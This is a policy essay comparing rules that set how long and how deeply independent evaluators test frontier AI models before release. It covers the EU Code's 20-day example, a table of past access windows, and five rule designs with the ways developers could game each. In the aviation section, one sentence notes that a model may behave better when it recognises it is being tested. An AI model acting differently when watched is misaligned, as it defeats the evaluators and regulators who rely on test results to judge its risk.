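Companies sign the EU Code voluntarily, as a way of complying with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires that evaluation teams receive information, staff, engineering help, suitable access to the model, and enough computing power to repeat failed runs. They must also have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives "at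 least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That signatory must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it may still release the model.

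WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also demand access to a model or have it withdrawn, though its AI Office prefers to start with talks. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

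AEF-1 is a checklist for judging whether an evaluation was independent and well resourced. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions: at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals, computing power for exploratory tests, sufficient time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. AEF-1's wording on time, which miclchen quotes as "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for substantially novel systems, is looser than the EU's.

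*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds loopholes in AEF-1's rules on independence. The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also don't address evaluators who soften a report in the hope of getting access to the next model. This problem would remain under any rule that lets developers choose their evaluators.

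Under SB 315, large frontier developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each year they must also hire an independent auditor to check that they comply with that section, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor does not have to test any model, so a developer whose published approach promised little outside testing could presumably pass every year. The audits also stay annual however fast capability grows.

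The Paris Call requires the least, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Its phrase "where appropriate" also adds little to what companies had already written in their own safety frameworks. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

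A less noticed reporting requirement in the EU Code could eventually help researchers measure testing effort. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that must describe the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. The AI Office may therefore already hold much of the data that system cards leave out. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are necessary under the Code.

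### The record against 20 business days

GPT-5 comes closest to 20 business days, and whether it qualifies depends on what counts.

| Model and evaluator | Weekdays | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR: first access to release | 20 | 100% |
| GPT-5, METR: active testing | about 15 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | 9–10 | 45–50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AISI | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AISI | 3 | 15% |
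| Claude Mythos 5.1, METR | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AISI | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | 15 | 75% |

For GPT-5, 15 is the fairer figure, since the Code's 20 days are for work on the evaluation.

A period shorter than 20 days doesn't automatically breach the Code, which gives 20 days as an example of an appropriate period for most cases, although Charnock and colleagues call it a requirement at one point in their paper on access levels. The right length also depends on how new the method is. Anthropic could argue that three days with Opus 4.6 were enough for AISI, which reused its tests, but even 20 days might have been too few for the new experiments that Apollo Research needed.

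The last four rows of the table cover three models that came out after enforcement began. The public record again isn't enough to tell whether anyone broke the rules. The 20 days might refer to the developer's own testing, which outsiders can't see, or the developer might have claimed the exception for similarly safe models. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so Anthropic may never have placed it on the EU market. Signatories must complete a full assessment before placing a model on that market. While a model remains inside the company, they mainly have to run lighter tests, at points in its development that they choose and justify themselves.

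The two appendices have some influence beyond the companies that signed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) uses them to assess the outside testing of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

### Five kinds of rule

The table lists five forms a stronger standard could take, with the easiest way to satisfy each on paper while avoiding the scrutiny it is supposed to bring.

| Rule | Trigger | Who measures it | How to game it |
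|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of days | Any frontier release | Developer and evaluator, from the calendar | Provide an early checkpoint, or slow access that several testers share |
| Minimum per doubling | Growth in capability | An evaluator or regulator, using an agreed measure | Push for a measure that rises slowly |
| Deeper access after large jumps | The gap between a new model and the last one fully assessed | Usually the developer, with quick benchmarks | Use benchmarks too easy to show the jump |
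| Share of development spending | The developer's budget | Accountants | Relabel product testing, or count free tokens at full price |
| No release without stated evidence | A decision to release | The developer's reviewers, outside assessors or a regulator | Demand only evidence that already exists |

### A fixed minimum

A rule giving evaluators a flat 20 days of access before every release would be easy to check, since developers and evaluators both know the dates. It would also at least double most of the access windows published so far. Tighter wording could prevent obvious ways around the rule, for example by requiring a stated token limit for each evaluator and at least five days with the final version.

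However, the requirement is the same whether a new model is 10% more capable than the last or ten times as capable. The total rises only with the number of releases. A company with three releases a year must give each evaluator 60 days, while one that makes the same progress over six releases must give 120. Companies might respond by saving up improvements for fewer, larger releases, which are harder to test.

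### A minimum per doubling

Tying the days to capability removes that problem. If C₁ is the capability of the last model tested and C₂ that of the new one, a rule of 20 days per doubling requires

days = 20 × log₂(C₂ / C₁)

When capability doubles every seven months, there are about 1.7 doublings in a year and the rule requires about 34 days. When it doubles every 3.6 months, there are 3.3 doublings and the rule requires about 67 days. The requirement therefore rises automatically when progress speeds up.

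The rule would also require more testing time for larger increases in capability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon only 18% longer than GPT-5's, so the rule would have required about five days, fewer than the nine or ten METR had. The horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the rule would have required 25 days, but AISI had three.

The weak point is the measurement, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 means the requirement could have been anywhere from two to 74 days of testing. No company can plan a release around that. Using the trend would be more practical than using the estimate for each model. At the recent pace, a developer would have to add five to six days of testing a month and could complete the total over the year. The requirement would keep growing while the company used a model only internally, a period that a rule starting at release would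 miss.

Somebody would still have to measure the capability trend, and developers and evaluators both have an interest in the result. Developers would prefer a measure that rises slowly. If the measure were perplexity, for example, they would have had to add very little testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An evaluator that both measured capability and did the testing would gain work whenever its estimate went up. A public body that neither develops nor tests models would be a better choice.

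Twenty days is also an arbitrary figure, and it would have to rise if each doubling took more work to check than the last.

### Deeper access after large jumps

A rule could require deeper access for evaluators instead of more days of testing, because extra time can't reveal what they have no means of seeing. Charnock and colleagues propose this kind of rule, with three access levels from AL1 to AL3. The EU's exception for similarly safe models works in the same way, since it removes the requirement for outside testing when the step in capability is small.

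To use that exception, a developer runs quick benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger. The new model must score no higher than an earlier "safe reference model", apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on sale before the Code existed. This requirement should stop many small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed.

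Easy benchmarks are a more serious weakness because they can make an improvement look small. Suppose the reference model answers 95% of the questions correctly, or odds of 19 to 1. A new model with twice those odds on every question scores 97.4%, and a developer could call the difference negligible. On a harder test where the reference model scores 50%, the same improvement produces a score of 67%. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, but this helps only in areas where a benchmark that is still hard exists.

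The Frontier Model Forum suggests basing outside testing on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. Far below the threshold, it may be enough for outsiders to check the developer's tests. Near or above it, they might also use their own methods. This has an advantage over measuring jumps, because a 10% improvement that crosses a threshold matters more than a tripling far below it. But it only works if testers can tell how far the model is from the threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.1, only two of the six risk areas had a test with clear room left for higher scores.

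### A share of development spending

A spending rule would require a developer to spend, say, 1% of its budget on outside testing. OpenAI's implied spending in 2024 was almost $9 billion, so 1% would have been nearly $90 million, or about 11 times METR's yearly budget at around that time.

Such a rule requires spending on testing without specifying what the money buys. Developers could easily inflate their contribution by counting free tokens. At $5 per million tokens, continuous use at the token limit METR has proposed would count as $100 million of support after about 35 days, although running the model would cost the developer far less. Spending is also only loosely related to danger. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model for half the price, its contribution to testing would fall too.

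The idea makes more sense as a way to fund evaluators than as a test of whether a particular model had enough scrutiny. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an industry fund for independent assessments, modeled on the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection bodies. If the money came from a common pool, no single developer could punish an evaluator by withdrawing funding.

### No release without stated evidence

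The last kind of rule requires the developer to keep testing until it can show that the risk is acceptable, without specifying how much testing to do. If it is harder to show that stronger models are safe, the amount of testing grows with capability automatically.

The EU Code already contains a version of such a rule. Signatories must define measurable risk levels based on capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. But each company sets its own criteria and judges the risks itself, and the AI Office reads its justification.

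OpenAI's safety cases are also of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The review before internal use is the more valuable addition, because a model can do harm long before it is released to the public.

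The value of a safety case depends on how well reviewers check it. The Frontier Model Forum says they should look for cases that treat a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, ignore unwelcome results, argue in a circle, or assume that attackers will miss simple tricks. It also warns that safeguards may not work as the documents describe. Reviewers therefore need test results from the system that the company will release.

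According to Transformer, AISI couldn't properly test the repaired safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A rule requiring independent confirmation that the fix worked would have made OpenAI wait, while one requiring only that OpenAI be satisfied would have changed nothing. The rule therefore has to specify what evidence is needed, and who must produce it, before the results are in.

OpenAI's proposed capability limits combine this approach with a capability trigger. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is stricter than a minimum per doubling, because a company that couldn't demonstrate those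 safeguards would have to stop, however many days of testing it had done.

Perplexity, the suggested measure of capability, is the weakest part of the plan. Kaplan of Anthropic objects that developers could easily game it and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which produces gains that perplexity doesn't capture. A rule could still tie testing to capability using a different measure, or several.

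### How aviation scales its scrutiny

For decades, aviation has applied more scrutiny where a failure would be more dangerous. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. The manufacturer first works out the worst thing a software failure could cause. This determines how many objectives the developers have to meet and how many of those need an independent check.

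| Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 26 | 2 |
| Major | 62 | 5 |
| Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |

In aviation's software rules, the number of objectives rises by only 15% between "major" and "catastrophic", but the number that need an independent check rises sixfold. The rules for the most dangerous software therefore mainly add independent checks. An AI rule built on the same principle would respond to a dangerous new ability by requiring that outsiders repeat the most important tests, with the access to do so properly, before requiring more tests of the same kind.

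The comparison with flight software has limits. "Independent" here means that someone other than the author does the check, and that person may work for the same company. Engineers also know in advance what flight software controls, while a general-purpose model has no fixed job and may have abilities that nobody planned. An AI regulator would have to infer the hazard from test results, which may be misleading because a model, unlike flight software, may behave better when it recognises a test.

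Combining these rules therefore looks more promising than using any one alone. Each release would depend on stated evidence, outsiders would have a short fixed minimum period to check that evidence, and a large jump in capability or a nearby threshold would require deeper access. The minimum per doubling would be most useful as a yearly check on whether total testing effort was falling behind.

### What the rules would cost

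Delay is the most common complaint. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and may postpone releases. At the recent pace, capability grows by about a quarter of a doubling in twenty business days, or about four weeks. A company that waited while its rivals didn't would fall behind by roughly that much.

A legal duty addresses much of this, because it applies to every company that sells such a model in the same market. Most of the waiting is also avoidable, because outsiders can test early checkpoints while the developer runs its own tests. Only the last few days of testing, on the final version, would then delay the release. The EU also lets a company send its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The regulator may then see the full evidence three weeks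 after the public gets the model.

Smaller developers have a stronger case, because a month of supervising outside testers is a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a start-up. The EU lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The safety chapter's lead drafters also expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon bring in hundreds of models, many far from the frontier.

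The exception for similarly safe models helps newcomers less than established developers, because a company must have detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights. An established developer can use its own previous model, but a start-up can't use a rival's closed model, even one that is plainly more capable than its own. A regulator could solve this by keeping a list of assessed models and their benchmark scores for any company to use as a comparison. Frontier developers would then carry most of the cost, as they should.

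The easiest objection to answer is that a rule could require four weeks of tests for a minor update, such as one that makes a model slightly better at formatting tables. If the rule set a minimum testing time per doubling of capability, a 10% gain would require less than three days, and ten such gains in a row would require about 27. The developer would still have to run a quick check each time, because a small change in general ability can come with a large change in a particular danger.

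The shortage of evaluators is harder to deal with. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If five companies each released six models a year, a fixed minimum of 20 days per model would require 600 days of work from one evaluation team, which has only about 250 working days a year. Requiring 20 days per doubling of capability would take about 333 days at the recent pace. Scaling the requirement to capability would direct scarce evaluators to the releases that need them most, but each area of risk would still need more than one full-time team.

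Developers can also use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse. The EU's second exception lets a developer proceed without a qualified evaluator if it can't find one, so a company that prefers less scrutiny has little reason to help new evaluators get started. A regulator could remove that excuse by offering its own testers as a last resort. This would require more staff than the AI Office had in 2025, when the drafters recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

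Requiring more testing could also lead companies to test for show. A company that must provide 20 days of testing can meet the requirement with unproductive days and still advertise them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

It also matters who controls the work, which a quota that counts participants would not measure. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan team ran a model itself. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access had at most partial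 independence.

The best protection against token testing is to make developers explain how they respond to the results. Under the EU Code, a company has to tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision. Charnock and colleagues go further and want developers to publish which recommendations from an embedded assessment they will adopt, with a plan and regular updates. A company could still run four weeks of testing just for show, but it would have to explain publicly why it ignored the results.

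The remaining problem is evaluators who avoid finding anything awkward. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that companies now assess their own models or choose who does, and proposes a central body for accreditation and funding. If that body also assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators would no longer lose their next job by reporting honestly. The EU has taken a smaller step for models already on sale. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.
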